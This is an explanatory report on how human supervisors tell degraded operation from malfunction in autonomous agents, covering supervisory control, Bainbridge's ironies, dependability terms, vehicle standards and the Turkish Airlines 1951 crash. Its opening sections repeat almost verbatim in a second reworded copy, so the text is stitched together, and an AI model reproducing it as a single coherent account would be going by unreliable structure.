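# Human supervision of AI agents: telling degraded operation from malfunction

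## What a human supervisor of an autonomous agent does

A human supervisor watches an autonomous agent and corrects, stops or replaces it when necessary. An agent is a machine that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal without a person approving every step, and the term covers vehicles as well as software. Supervisors often see an agent slow down, stop, request help or return a poor result. They then have to judge whether it is in degraded operation, handling bad conditions as its designers intended, or has a malfunction and is departing from its design.

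Suppose a delivery robot travelling along a pavement before dawn slows from walking pace to a crawl. There may be fog, which scatters back some of the laser light the robot uses to measure distance. The software then slows the robot because it can no longer detect obstacles far ahead. Or the air may be clear and the distance sensor may be failing, which produces the same short, ragged readings and the same slowdown. In both cases, the supervisor, some kilometres away, sees a low speed, a short sensing range and a murky camera picture.

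The supervisor can make two mistakes: stopping a sound robot or letting a faulty one continue. Stopping a sound robot delays the delivery, leaves an obstacle on a foggy pavement and means someone has to fetch the machine. Taking over by remote control may be worse, because a person watching blurred video then replaces software that was handling the fog correctly. Letting a faulty robot continue does no harm at first, but a sensor that reports obstacles where there are none may later miss a real one, and the robot could speed up towards it.

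People have died from both errors. *A Review of Human-Automation Interaction Failures and Lessons Learned* (Sheridan and Nadler, 2006) covers 37 accidents in aviation, shipping, process plants and elsewhere. One of the observations it adapts from a 2004 book by Asaf Degani is that in some emergencies people switched automation off and then recovered too slowly or incorrectly by hand, while in others they left it on and it was not robust enough.

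### Supervisory control

The usual account of the supervisor's job comes from Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a primer on air-defence crews for the US Army, traces this account to a problem in space flight. Signals can take minutes or hours to reach a distant spacecraft, so nobody on the ground can steer it in real time. Sheridan proposed splitting the control intelligence between the people on the ground and the systems on board.

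Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, defined supervisory control as an arrangement in which a person uses a computer to interpret what is happening and gives subgoals to a computer, which then tries to achieve them automatically. His diagrams usually contain two computers. One interacts with the person, the other runs the task, and the link between them often has a delay or limited bandwidth. The delivery robot fits this arrangement well. Its supervisor sees only what the sensor measured, the onboard software interpreted, the link carried and the desk computer drew on the screen.

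The job has five parts in the version that Hawley and colleagues reproduce:

- planning, which for the robot means choosing the round and the streets it may use;
- instructing (Sheridan's word is "teaching"), or giving the computer its goals and limits;
- monitoring, or dividing attention among displays to check that all is well;
- intervening, either with new instructions or by taking direct control;
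- learning from what happened, so as to predict the system better next time.

Sheridan arranged these functions as nested loops. Monitoring leads to more monitoring, because a supervisor who sees an odd reading looks again. Intervening usually leads back to instructing, because a stopped robot needs a new goal. Learning leads back to planning, perhaps weeks later, for example when the supervisor removes a foggy riverside street from the morning round.

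A short statement by Sheridan in *Automation* lists six functions instead of five, adding diagnosis of problems between monitoring and intervening. Diagnosis deserves its own place because a supervisor can notice the slowdown at once without knowing what caused it. *The psychodynamics of human-machine interaction* describes a supervisor who works through a talented assistant and must estimate the state of the system before deciding whether it needs human skill. Sheridan and Nadler have the supervisor step in if the automation fails, but also if it works and isn't robust enough for the situation, so intervention doesn't always imply a fault.

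### Who supervises, and with what

The people who do this work have very different amounts of time, information and power.

Airline pilots sit inside the machine they supervise. They have instruments, a window and the feel of the aircraft's motion, and they can disconnect the autopilot at any moment. But they have to keep the aircraft flying while they work out what is wrong, and noticing a problem also takes time. *Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019), a review of research on how people detect failures, cites a simulator study in which 29 general-aviation pilots took between 21 and 85 seconds to respond when the autopilot began to pitch the aircraft slowly.

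Operators in a nuclear control room have far more instruments than a pilot and no direct view of the process. They can shut the reactor down, at great expense, but must keep cooling it afterwards. How much time they have depends on the failure. In a 1983 paper, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge considered manual shutdown workable where the process can be left for several minutes. For failures that develop within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant.

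Remote assistants for robotaxis (driverless taxis) work in an office and help when a vehicle sends a request. They typically see camera images and a map over a mobile link. Often they can only give advice, such as confirming that a lane is closed or suggesting a way round an obstruction, while the vehicle's software keeps driving. A taxi can usually stop and wait, so an assistant may have more time to respond than a pilot would, unless the taxi has stopped somewhere dangerous, such as a railway crossing. Assistants also tend to join late and may not know what happened to the vehicle in the previous ten minutes.

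A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text and, when used in an agent, commands. An agent built on one has two kinds of supervisor. The user sets the task, and the operator is the organisation or team that runs the agent for others and decides what it may access. Both work mainly from logs, which include the agent's own account of what it did. They can usually halt a run or withdraw permissions, but this control is limited because an agent can take many steps while a person reads about one, and some steps, such as sending an email, can't be undone.

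A supervisor's power to intervene depends on the level of automation. Sheridan's ten-level scale, which Hawley and colleagues also reproduce, runs from a computer that offers no help to one that ignores the person. Near the middle, the computer acts only if the person approves. At the next level, the person has a limited time to veto the action. At higher levels, the computer acts and then reports, or reports only when asked. An agent, as this report uses the term, starts at about the veto level, so its supervisor has to notice a problem to prevent it.

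The common phrase "human in the loop" hides these differences. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) point out in *Humanwashing* that it conflates a loop of information, in which someone stays informed and normally does nothing, with a loop of control, in which instructions flow back and change what the machine does. A supervisor who can read every log but has no working stop button is only in the loop of information. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires effective human oversight, but according to *Humanwashing*, what this means legally is not yet clear.

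### Mental models

Supervisors can't see everything a system does, so they rely on a mental model, their understanding of how it works, to predict and explain its behavior. According to Sheridan's 1984 report, this helps with control because a person can run a trial mentally and predict the result before acting, instead of having to try things on the real system to see what happens. A supervisor who knows that fog scatters laser light, and not only that the robot sometimes slows down, will expect it to speed up when the fog lifts. If the robot is still crawling after the sun comes out, that supervisor has reason to suspect the sensor.

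A detailed model can also be wrong. Sheridan distinguishes knowledge, or how specific a person's expectations are, from calibration, or how well those expectations match the truth or somebody else's expectations. Poor calibration can be hard to correct. Sheridan cites William Rouse's finding that people searching for a fault look for evidence that confirms their hypothesis and pay little attention to evidence against it, even when it would be just as useful.

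Sheridan and Nadler note that an accident can begin when either the person's mental model or the software's model of the process diverges from reality. The two errors can combine, as with the failing sensor. The software registers a street full of obstacles that aren't there, and a supervisor who had read a fog warning that morning would find its behaviour reasonable.

### What passive monitoring does to awareness

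A supervisor uses a mental model to understand how the robot behaves in general. Researchers call knowing what it is doing now "situation awareness", which involves perceiving what is going on, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, studied how automation affects situation awareness. They gave people a navigation task automated with an expert system (a program that applies rules taken from human experts), which then failed. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. How much control people had kept was a major factor in how much awareness they lost. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of this loss was the change from actively processing information to passively receiving it.

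In a later set of slides, Endsley splits the difficulty into detecting that the system has failed and understanding its state. An alarm can do much of the detecting, but it helps less with the understanding a supervisor needs to tell fog from a bad sensor.

Studies disagree on whether people detect failures better when they control a system or when they watch it. Gawron's review describes a series of experiments by Colin Kessel and Christopher Wickens in which people tracked a moving target and the dynamics of the control system changed without warning. People who were steering detected the change faster and more accurately than people who were watching an automatic controller steer. But in a 1977 study, 15 professional pilots landing a simulator in zero visibility missed some failures on an axis they were flying by hand and none on an axis the autopilot was flying.

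Rouse offered a reconciliation that Gawron finds plausible. Controlling a system helps a person notice faults if it provides useful cues and leaves enough attention to use them; otherwise it just adds work. If so, passive monitoring impairs fault detection most when the manual task would have been fairly light. This does not mean that a supervisor with six robots would do better by driving one of them.

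Another result in the same review probably matters more for agents. In a 1996 experiment, people who were also doing two other tasks detected 70% of engine malfunctions when they monitored the engine manually, but fewer than 40% when the monitoring was automated. In another experiment by the same group, people caught fewer of the automation's failures when it was more reliable. A more reliable agent has fewer faults, but if these results hold outside the laboratory, its supervisor is less likely to catch each one.

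### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge (1983) explained in *Ironies of Automation* why this problem comes more from design than from lazy operators. Her paper deals mainly with process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. She argued that designers automate because they regard people as unreliable, then leave people an arbitrary collection of hard tasks that the designers couldn't work out how to automate. Hawley and colleagues add that a person with an incoherent set of duties will struggle to form a mental model of the process at all.

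The same automation deprives operators of the practice they need for hard cases. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may take over as a novice, and knowledge becomes harder to retrieve when people rarely use it. The person who takes over also lacks a feel for the current state of the plant. Bainbridge mentions manual operators who came in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an emergency leaves no time for that. She also notes that when an out-of-practice operator acts and the process responds oddly, it is difficult to tell whether the system is faulty or the operator misjudged the action.

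Monitoring is also difficult. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. When a computer makes decisions faster than a person can, and on more factors, a human monitor cannot check in real time that it is following its rules. The monitor can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and if the designers brought in the computer because human judgement was inadequate, it is unclear how far that judgement can be trusted. *AI and the ironies of automation*, a commentator's blog post, applies her analysis to people who monitor AI agents doing office work. The analysis seems to me to fit in principle, but the post presents an argument without any measurements.

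## What a human supervisor of an autonomous agent does

A human supervisor watches an autonomous system, meaning a machine that runs by itself, and corrects, stops or replaces it when necessary. The system is an agent if it chooses and carries out actions towards a goal without a person approving every step, whether it is a vehicle or software. Supervisors often see an agent slow down, stop, ask for help or return a poor result. They then have to judge whether it is in degraded operation (coping with bad conditions as its designers intended) or malfunctioning (departing from its design).

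Suppose a delivery robot on a pavement slows from walking pace to a crawl before dawn. The cause may be fog, which scatters back some of the laser light the robot uses to measure distance. The software then slows the robot because it can no longer detect obstacles far ahead. Or the air may be clear and the distance sensor may be failing, which produces the same short, ragged readings and the same slowdown. In both cases, the remote supervisor sees a low speed, a short sensing range and a murky camera picture.

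The supervisor can make two mistakes. One is to stop a robot that is working properly, which delays the delivery, leaves an obstacle on a foggy pavement and means someone has to fetch the machine. Taking over by remote control may be worse, because a person with a blurred video picture then replaces software that was handling the fog correctly. The other mistake is to let a faulty robot continue. This does no harm at first, but a sensor that reports obstacles where there are none may later miss a real one, and the robot could speed up towards it.

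Both errors have ended in disaster. *A Review of Human-Automation Interaction Failures and Lessons Learned* (Sheridan and Nadler, 2006) covers 37 accidents in aviation, shipping, process plants and elsewhere. It observes, adapting a 2004 book by Asaf Degani, that in some emergencies people switched automation off and then recovered too slowly or incorrectly by hand, while in others they left it on and it was not robust enough to cope.

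### Supervisory control

The usual account of the supervisor's job comes from Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a primer on air-defence crews for the US Army, traces it to a problem in space flight. A signal to a distant spacecraft can take minutes or hours, so nobody on the ground can steer it in real time. Sheridan proposed splitting the control intelligence between the people on the ground and the systems on board.

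Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, defined supervisory control as a situation in which a person interprets what is happening with a computer's help and gives subgoals to a computer, which then tries to achieve them automatically. His diagrams often contain two computers, one that communicates with the person and one that runs the task, typically with a delay or a narrow communication link between them. The delivery robot fits this well. Its supervisor never observes the robot directly and sees only what the desk computer draws on the screen, using data that the sensor measured, the onboard software interpreted and the link carried.

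The job has five parts in the version that Hawley and colleagues reproduce:

- planning, which for the robot means choosing the round and the streets it may use;
- instructing (Sheridan's word is "teaching"), or giving the computer its goals and limits;
- monitoring, or dividing attention among displays to check that all is well;
- intervening, either with new instructions or by taking direct control;
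- learning from what happened, so as to predict the system better next time.

Sheridan arranged these functions as nested loops. Monitoring leads to more monitoring, because an odd reading makes the supervisor look again. Intervening usually leads back to instructing, because a stopped robot needs a new goal. Learning leads back to planning, perhaps weeks later, for example when the supervisor removes a foggy riverside street from the morning round.

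A short statement by Sheridan, in *Automation*, lists six functions instead of five. The added function, diagnosing problems when they occur, comes between monitoring and intervening. It is listed separately because a supervisor can notice at once that an agent has slowed to a crawl and still not know why. *The psychodynamics of human-machine interaction* describes the supervisor as working through a talented assistant and having to estimate the state of the system before deciding whether it needs more human skill. Intervention doesn't always imply a fault. In Sheridan and Nadler's account, the supervisor steps in if the automation fails or isn't robust enough.

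### Who supervises, and with what

The people who do this work have very different amounts of time, information and power.

Airline pilots supervise the autopilot from inside the aircraft, where they have instruments, a window and the feel of the aircraft's motion. They can disconnect the autopilot, but they can't pause the flight while they work out what is wrong. Noticing a fault also takes time. *Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019), a review of research on how people detect failures, cites a simulator study in which 29 general-aviation pilots took between 21 and 85 seconds to respond when a fault began to pitch the aircraft slowly.

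Operators in a nuclear control room rely on instruments because they cannot see the process directly. They can shut the reactor down, but this is expensive, and they must keep cooling it afterwards. How much time they have to act depends on the failure. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on people who monitor automated plants, Bainbridge (1983) thought manual shutdown was workable if the process could wait several minutes, but she wanted a reliable automatic response for failures that develop within seconds. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant.

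Remote assistants of robotaxis (driverless taxis) work in an office and help when a vehicle sends a request. They typically see camera images and a map over a mobile link. Often they can only give advice, such as confirming that a lane is closed or proposing a way round an obstruction, while the vehicle's software keeps driving. A taxi can usually stop and wait, so assistants may have more time to respond than a pilot would, unless the taxi has stopped on a railway crossing. They also tend to join late, and may know nothing about the vehicle's last ten minutes.

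Software agents built on language models (programs trained on large amounts of text to produce text and, in an agent, commands) have two kinds of supervisor. The user is the person who set the task. The operator is the organisation or team that runs the agent for others and decides what it may access. Both work mainly from logs, which are partly the agent's own account of its actions. They can usually halt a run or withdraw permissions, but this may come too late, because an agent can take many steps while a person reads about one, and some steps, such as sending an email, can't be undone.

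A supervisor's power to intervene depends on the level of automation. Sheridan's ten-level scale runs from a computer that offers no help to one that ignores the person entirely. In the middle of the scale, the computer acts only if the person approves. At the next level, the person has a limited time to veto the action. At higher levels, the computer acts and then reports, or reports only when asked. An agent in the sense used here starts at about the veto level, so its supervisor has to notice a problem to prevent it.

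The phrase "human in the loop" hides these differences. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) point out in *Humanwashing* that it conflates a loop of information, in which someone stays informed and normally does nothing, with a loop of control, in which instructions go back to the machine and change what it does. For example, a supervisor who can read every log but has no working stop button has information without control. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires effective human oversight, but *Humanwashing* argues that the legal meaning of this is not yet clear.

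### Mental models

Supervisors can't see everything a system does, so they rely on a mental model, an understanding of how the system works that lets them predict and explain its behavior. Sheridan's 1984 report explains why this matters for control. A person without a mental model can presumably only make real trials and see what happens, whereas a person with one can run the trial mentally first and predict the result. A supervisor who knows that fog scatters laser light will expect the robot to speed up when the fog lifts. If the robot is still crawling when the sun comes out, that supervisor has a reason to suspect the sensor, unlike someone who knows only that the robot "sometimes goes slow."

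A detailed model can also be wrong. Sheridan distinguishes knowledge, meaning how specific a person's expectations are, from calibration, meaning how well those expectations match the truth or someone else's expectations. People with very specific expectations can be badly calibrated, and they may not find out. Sheridan cites William Rouse's observation that people searching for a fault look for evidence that confirms their hypothesis and pay little attention to evidence against it, even though that evidence may be just as useful.

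Sheridan and Nadler note that an accident can begin when either the person's mental model or the software's model of the process diverges from reality. With the failing sensor, both can happen at once. The software's model wrongly shows a street full of obstacles, and a supervisor who read a fog warning that morning would find the machine's behaviour reasonable.

### What passive monitoring does to awareness

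A mental model covers how the robot behaves in general, while situation awareness covers what is happening now: perceiving it, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied how automation affects situation awareness. They automated a navigation task with an expert system (a program that applies human experts' rules), which then failed. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. How much control people had kept was a major factor in how much awareness they lost. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of the loss was the change from actively processing information to passively receiving it.

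In slides on the same problem, Endsley lists detecting that the system has failed and understanding its state as separate difficulties. An alarm can do much of the detecting, but it helps less with understanding the system's state, which a supervisor needs to do to tell fog from a bad sensor.

Evidence is mixed on whether people detect failures less well when they watch a system than when they control it. Gawron describes experiments by Kessel and Wickens in which people did a tracking task with a joystick and the system's dynamics changed without warning. Those who were steering detected the change faster and more accurately than those who were watching an automatic controller steer. But in a 1977 study, 15 professional pilots landing a simulator in zero visibility missed some failures on an axis they were flying by hand and none on an axis the autopilot was flying.

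Rouse proposed a way to reconcile the conflicting findings that Gawron finds plausible. Controlling a system helps a person notice faults if it provides useful cues and leaves enough attention to use them; otherwise it only adds work. If so, passive monitoring impairs fault detection most when the manual task would have been fairly light. A supervisor of six robots would not necessarily do better by driving one of them.

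Another result in the same review probably matters more for agents. In work from 1996, people detected 70% of engine malfunctions when they did an engine-monitoring task manually alongside two other tasks, but fewer than 40% when automation did the engine task and they only monitored it. In another experiment by the same group, people caught fewer of the automation's failures when it was more reliable. A more reliable agent therefore has fewer faults to catch, but if this result holds outside the laboratory, its supervisor is also less likely to catch each one.

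### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge explained in 1983 why this problem comes more from design than from lazy operators. She argued that designers automate because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate, which can be an arbitrary collection of hard cases. Hawley and colleagues add that a person with an incoherent set of leftover duties will struggle to form any mental model of the process.

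The same automation takes away the practice that operators need for the hard cases. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so an expert who has spent a long time monitoring may perform like a novice when taking over. Knowledge also becomes harder to retrieve when people rarely use it. The person taking over also lacks a feel for the current state of the plant. Bainbridge mentions manual operators who came in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get this feel, but an emergency doesn't allow time for that. She adds that when an out-of-practice operator acts and the process responds oddly, it is difficult to tell whether the system is faulty or the operator misjudged the action.

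Monitoring is also difficult. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. Where a computer makes decisions faster than a person can, and takes more factors into account, the monitor cannot check in real time that it is following its rules. The monitor can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and if the designers brought in the computer because human judgement was inadequate, it is unclear how far that judgement can be trusted. *AI and the ironies of automation*, a commentator's blog post, applies her analysis to people who monitor AI agents doing office work. The parallel is easy to see, though the post contains no measurements to support it.

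Bainbridge also notes that an automatic controller can hide a fault by counteracting its effects, so that no trend appears until the fault is beyond control. Sheridan and Nadler recount a 1985 case in which a China Airlines 747 lost power in its rightmost engine and began to roll right. The autopilot countered by rolling left. The pilot, who had his hands off the controls while he tried to diagnose the engine, missed the turned control wheel, the sideslip and the falling speed, which were among the few signs of how much the autopilot was compensating. The aircraft pitched down and the right wing dropped before he switched to manual control and recovered at 9,500 feet.

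Bainbridge concluded that "automatic systems should fail obviously", and that engineers should not aim for graceful degradation in computers, because it makes failures harder to monitor. Gawron's review gives some supporting evidence from simulated landings in 1968. Pilots missed 5 of 216 failures in which the autopilot drifted off, but 39 of 216 in which it went dead and nothing moved. Still, Bainbridge's advice is hard to apply to the delivery robot, because slowing down in fog is graceful degradation, and few people would want a robot that stops completely in light mist. But a robot that slows smoothly for fog will also slow smoothly when a sensor reports fog-like readings in clear air, and the supervisor will see the same screen in both cases.

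## Degraded operation, malfunction and inadequate design

What separates a robot that crawls because of fog from one that crawls because of a bad sensor is how its behaviour relates to the design. A supervisor therefore needs to know what the designers wanted the robot to do in these conditions, and also whether that was a good idea. This gives three cases:

- Degraded operation is reduced performance that the design provides for under degraded conditions, which are circumstances that reduce what a system can do, such as bad weather, a lost link or a failed component. The robot slows down in fog because its designers wanted it to.
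- A malfunction is behaviour that departs from what the design specifies for the conditions at hand. The robot crawls in clear air, where the design calls for walking pace.
- A design insufficiency is behaviour that follows the design, where the specification or the achievable performance is inadequate for the situation. The robot slows in fog to exactly the speed its designers chose, and at that speed it still can't stop in time for a child.

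These definitions depend on the operating conditions, not on how bad the result is. A robot that slows to a crawl is behaving correctly in fog but not in sunshine, so the supervisor has to assess the street as well as the robot. An indicator light that is stuck on is a malfunction even though it hardly matters, while degraded operation can delay every delivery in a district for a morning.

Designers can specify behaviour only for situations they thought of. A system's operating envelope is the range of conditions for which they designed and tested it. Outside that range, the design may contain a single instruction, usually to stop, or none. If a robot drives into a flooded underpass, a situation nobody considered, it hasn't departed from any specification. This is better called design insufficiency than malfunction, because the gap is in the specification.

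### Fault, error and failure

Computer engineers have a more detailed vocabulary for how systems go wrong. The usual reference is *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, which builds on committee work that began in 1980. It defines a system's service as the behaviour its users perceive. A failure is an event in which the service departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of an error.

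Suppose the seal around the robot's distance sensor has a crack. The crack is a fault, which lies dormant until a damp morning, when moisture gets in and makes the distance readings too short. The robot's internal map now contains obstacles that do not exist, which is an error. The error has no effect while the robot is parked in the depot, but if the robot is out on its round, it slows to a crawl even though its path is clear, and this is a failure.

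Many errors never cause a failure. Avižienis and colleagues give two reasons: a spare or duplicate part may compensate for the error, or the system may never need the wrong data, perhaps because it overwrites the data first. A supervisor can therefore watch a robot with several active faults and see nothing unusual. When the robot does fail, the supervisor observes the failure but has to infer the fault. The definition of a fault allows for this by calling it the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error.

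Some failures trigger a warning and some don't. The warning mechanism can also fail, by raising a false alarm or by giving no alarm when it should. The term "silent failure" has two meanings. Avižienis and colleagues use it for a failure in which the system delivers no output at all. In this reference, as in much recent writing on AI, it means a failure that produces no alarm and leaves the output looking normal. Avižienis and colleagues would call that an unsignalled failure of content. The difference matters to a supervisor, who will soon notice a robot that sends nothing and may never notice one that sends a plausible but false map.

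"Failure" is also a broader term than "malfunction". In the 2004 definitions, a service can fail because it does not comply with its specification, or because the specification did not properly describe what the system was for. The second kind of failure is a design insufficiency, caused by a fault in the specification such as an omission or an unwarranted assumption. People may not recognise the event as a failure until its consequences appear. Avižienis and colleagues therefore accept that failures can be "subjective and disputable".

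### Graceful degradation and fallback modes

Engineers often try to design systems so that losing a part reduces the service instead of stopping it, which is called graceful degradation. A fallback mode is a state with fewer functions or lower performance that the system is designed to enter when it loses something it needs for full operation. Avižienis and colleagues mention slow, limited and emergency service as modes that a specification may identify.

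A system in a degraded mode can be described both as having suffered a partial failure and as not malfunctioning. Its users have lost something they had before, but the system is doing what its specification requires after such a loss. Degraded operation is also broader than partial failure in one respect, because fog can slow a robot in which nothing has failed.

For a fallback to work, the system has to detect that something is wrong, stop relying on the affected part and switch to a mode that works without it. It should also tell the supervisor. If detection fails, the fallback never starts, and the system carries on with bad data. If only the message fails, the supervisor sees good performance and doesn't know how little protection is left. For example, a robot that uses whichever of its two distance sensors works will drive normally after losing one, then have no distance readings when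 it loses the other. Avižienis and colleagues warn that compensating for faults in this way, which they call fault masking, can conceal a gradual loss of spare capacity until the loss is fatal. They note that practical designs therefore generally combine masking with error detection.

A robotaxi's most familiar fallback is the minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state, ideally at the side of the road, that the vehicle enters when it can't or shouldn't finish its trip. The cause may be a fault, such as a failed steering motor, or conditions outside the vehicle's operating envelope, such as heavy snow. A taxi stopped at the kerb with its hazard lights flashing may therefore be working properly.

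The terminology is changing. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. The guidance for these rules, which GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft guidance and interpretation document* (2026) summarises, uses "mitigated risk condition" instead of "minimal risk condition". The more modest name is probably better, because a car that stops in a traffic lane has reduced some risks and created others, and nobody has shown that the total is minimal.

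Regulators have not settled how to classify a stop in an unsafe place. In April 2026, the engineering body SAE proposed new wording for the item under which manufacturers report that a vehicle failed to reach a mitigated risk condition (MRC). Its rationale, in SAE's *Annex 3-Failure to achieve an MRC* (2026), is that the regulation does not require a report when the vehicle reaches the condition in an unsafe place, and does not define an unsafe place. On that reading, a taxi that stops on a railway crossing has achieved its MRC, so the manufacturer would not have to report a failure under this item, though other reporting duties might still cover the event. The stop would be a clear case of design insufficiency, because the fallback ran as specified and still left the passengers in danger.

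### Two standards for road vehicles

Carmakers have divided malfunction and design insufficiency between two international standards. The first edition of ISO 26262 (ISO, 2011) covered only hazards caused by the malfunctioning behaviour of safety-related electrical and electronic systems, including their interactions. It did not cover how well a system performs when working normally, even for functions such as adaptive cruise control that have their own performance standards.

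That division suits a brake controller, which will stop the car if every part meets its specification. It suits automated driving less well, because a camera, a computer and their software can all work correctly and the car can still fail to detect a pedestrian in a dark coat. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), also known as ISO 21448, covers this kind of hazard. It deals with unreasonable risk from "functional insufficiencies" at two levels. The specification of what the whole vehicle should do may be inadequate, or an electronic element inside the vehicle may have an inadequate specification or not perform well enough.

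ISO 26262 thus covers a loose camera connector, and ISO 21448 covers a working camera dazzled by a low sun. ISO 21448, the newer standard, excludes any fault that ISO 26262 covers, as well as functions that engineers already know how to design and test, such as airbags. It is meant for functions that depend on complex sensors and algorithms for an accurate picture of the surroundings. It also applies to remote assistance that can affect the vehicle's decisions and lead to a hazard, so remote supervisors fall within its scope.

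Degraded operation has no standard of its own in this scheme, but it appears as a remedy in both standards. A vehicle may slow down because a sensor has failed, or because the sensor works but can't detect objects far enough ahead. Dividing problems by cause helps an engineer who has time to trace each hazard in a design. It is less helpful to a remote assistant, who at first knows only that the car has stopped, not which standard covers the problem.

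### The wider sense of "degraded"

Nuclear engineers use "degraded" differently. In December 2025, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published *Managing the Effects of Degraded Digital Instrumentation and Control Conditions*, a report on how failing digital instruments and controls affect control-room operators. It applies the word to everything from a relatively minor loss of functionality to complete failure. An earlier draft dates from 2010, so this usage isn't new.

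The wide sense of "degraded" makes sense for the NRC's purpose, which was to guide its reviewers in judging whether a control room helps operators detect and manage degraded conditions. A drifting sensor and a dead one both belong in that review, and operators may need a backup for either. But the NRC also counts systems that operate "differently" than intended as degraded, which would include many malfunctions. If one person supervising robots hands over to another with the words "number six is degraded", the colleague needs to know whether to leave the robot alone or fetch it. They can tell from the message only if "degraded" has the narrow sense, in which the design provides for the reduced performance.

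### Conditions against behaviour

The definitions fit into a table with conditions in rows and behaviour in columns. All the examples concern the delivery robot.

| Conditions | As designed, and adequate | As designed, but inadequate: **design insufficiency** | Not as designed: malfunction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal operation: it drives at walking pace in clear air | It drives into a glass door, because laser light passes through glass and nobody specified another check | It crawls in clear air, because a software bug has filled its memory |
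| Degraded | Degraded operation: it slows down in fog | It stops in fog, as specified, on a tram track | It keeps to walking pace in thick fog, because the rule that should slow it does not run |

The full memory is an example of what Avižienis and colleagues call software aging, in which small errors build up until performance declines or the program fails. A restart usually clears the problem for a while, so a supervisor may think it was temporary.

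When thick fog makes the other robots on a street slow down or stop, the one that keeps its speed is probably the most worrying. It is the only one that appears to be working well, so a supervisor who looks for slow or stopped machines will overlook it and may even think the others are performing worse.

The rows of the table are less distinct than they look. Mist thickens gradually, and the designers had to choose a visibility at which the robot starts to slow down. Near that threshold, a supervisor may be unable to tell which row applies, and two robots a street apart may behave differently even though both are working properly.

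### When a part fails and the whole copes

Suppose one of a robot's two distance sensors fails. The robot detects the failure, switches to the other sensor, halves its speed and sends a message. Although the sensor has malfunctioned, the robot is in degraded operation rather than malfunctioning, because its designers planned for this loss.

Whether an event counts as degraded operation or malfunction depends on which level of the system is being considered. In the scheme of Avižienis and colleagues, systems consist of components that are themselves systems, and the failure of a component is a fault in the system that contains it. Whether that fault causes a failure at a higher level depends largely on the redundancy between the two levels. The same applies to a fleet of robots. If one robot breaks down completely and a spare takes over its round, the robot has failed, but the fleet is in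 degraded operation.

A sensible rule is to judge faults at the level where one can act. A mechanic who can replace a sensor needs to know whether the sensor is faulty. If a remote supervisor can only stop the robot or let it continue, they need to know whether the robot as a whole is behaving as designed. The two can misunderstand each other if they say "faulty" without specifying whether they mean the sensor or the robot. For example, the mechanic may report a fault in a robot that is safe to leave running until the evening.

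A robot may instead have a sensor that is failing undetected and returning fog-like readings in clear air. Its slow-down rule works properly, but on false data. If the designers specified a self-check that should have caught the bad sensor, the robot has malfunctioned. If they specified no such check, the robot has a design insufficiency as well as a broken sensor. Either way, its report of fog is false, so the supervisor can't use it to explain the slowdown. The report from the robot that detected its dead sensor is true and useful.

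### Turkish Airlines flight 1951

On 25 February 2009, a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 from Istanbul crashed in a field about 1.5 kilometres short of a runway at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. Nine of the 135 people on board died, including all three pilots. The official investigation report is the Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol Airport, 25 February 2009* (2010).

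The aircraft had two radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground. The autothrottle, which controls engine thrust, used the left one and would switch to the right one only if the system detected an error in the left. During the approach, the left altimeter gave a height of -8 feet, and the system treated this as valid. The Board never found out why the altimeter gave that reading.

At about 2,000 feet, the autothrottle entered a mode called "retard flare", which reduces thrust to idle just before touchdown. One condition for this mode was a radio height below 27 feet, which the incorrect reading of -8 feet met. Meanwhile the right-hand autopilot, which had the correct height, kept the aircraft on its descent path by raising the nose as the speed fell. At 750 feet, the speed dropped below the 144 knots the crew had selected. A warning of an approaching stall went off 24 seconds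 later, at 460 feet.

The engines had by then been idling for about a minute and a half. For most of that time, idle thrust looked normal because air traffic control had brought the aircraft in above the usual descent path. The aircraft had to lose both height and speed, so a working autothrottle would also have reduced thrust. The displays showed "RETARD", and later the low speed and the high nose, but the crew did not react to them before the stall warning.

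Nobody disputes that the altimeter malfunctioned, but the autothrottle is harder to assign to one of the three cases. Its logic did what it was built to do with the number it received. But the Dutch Safety Board referred to its "incorrect operation" and recommended improving it "in accordance with the design specifications", which sounds more like a malfunction.

Whether the autothrottle met its specification depends on how the specification is worded. It did what it should if the rule was to command idle thrust when the left altimeter read less than 27 feet. But if the rule was to do so when the aircraft was less than 27 feet above the ground, the autothrottle broke it, because the aircraft was nearly 2,000 feet too high. Engineers who write code need the first wording because a program has access only to readings, while a pilot cares about the actual height.

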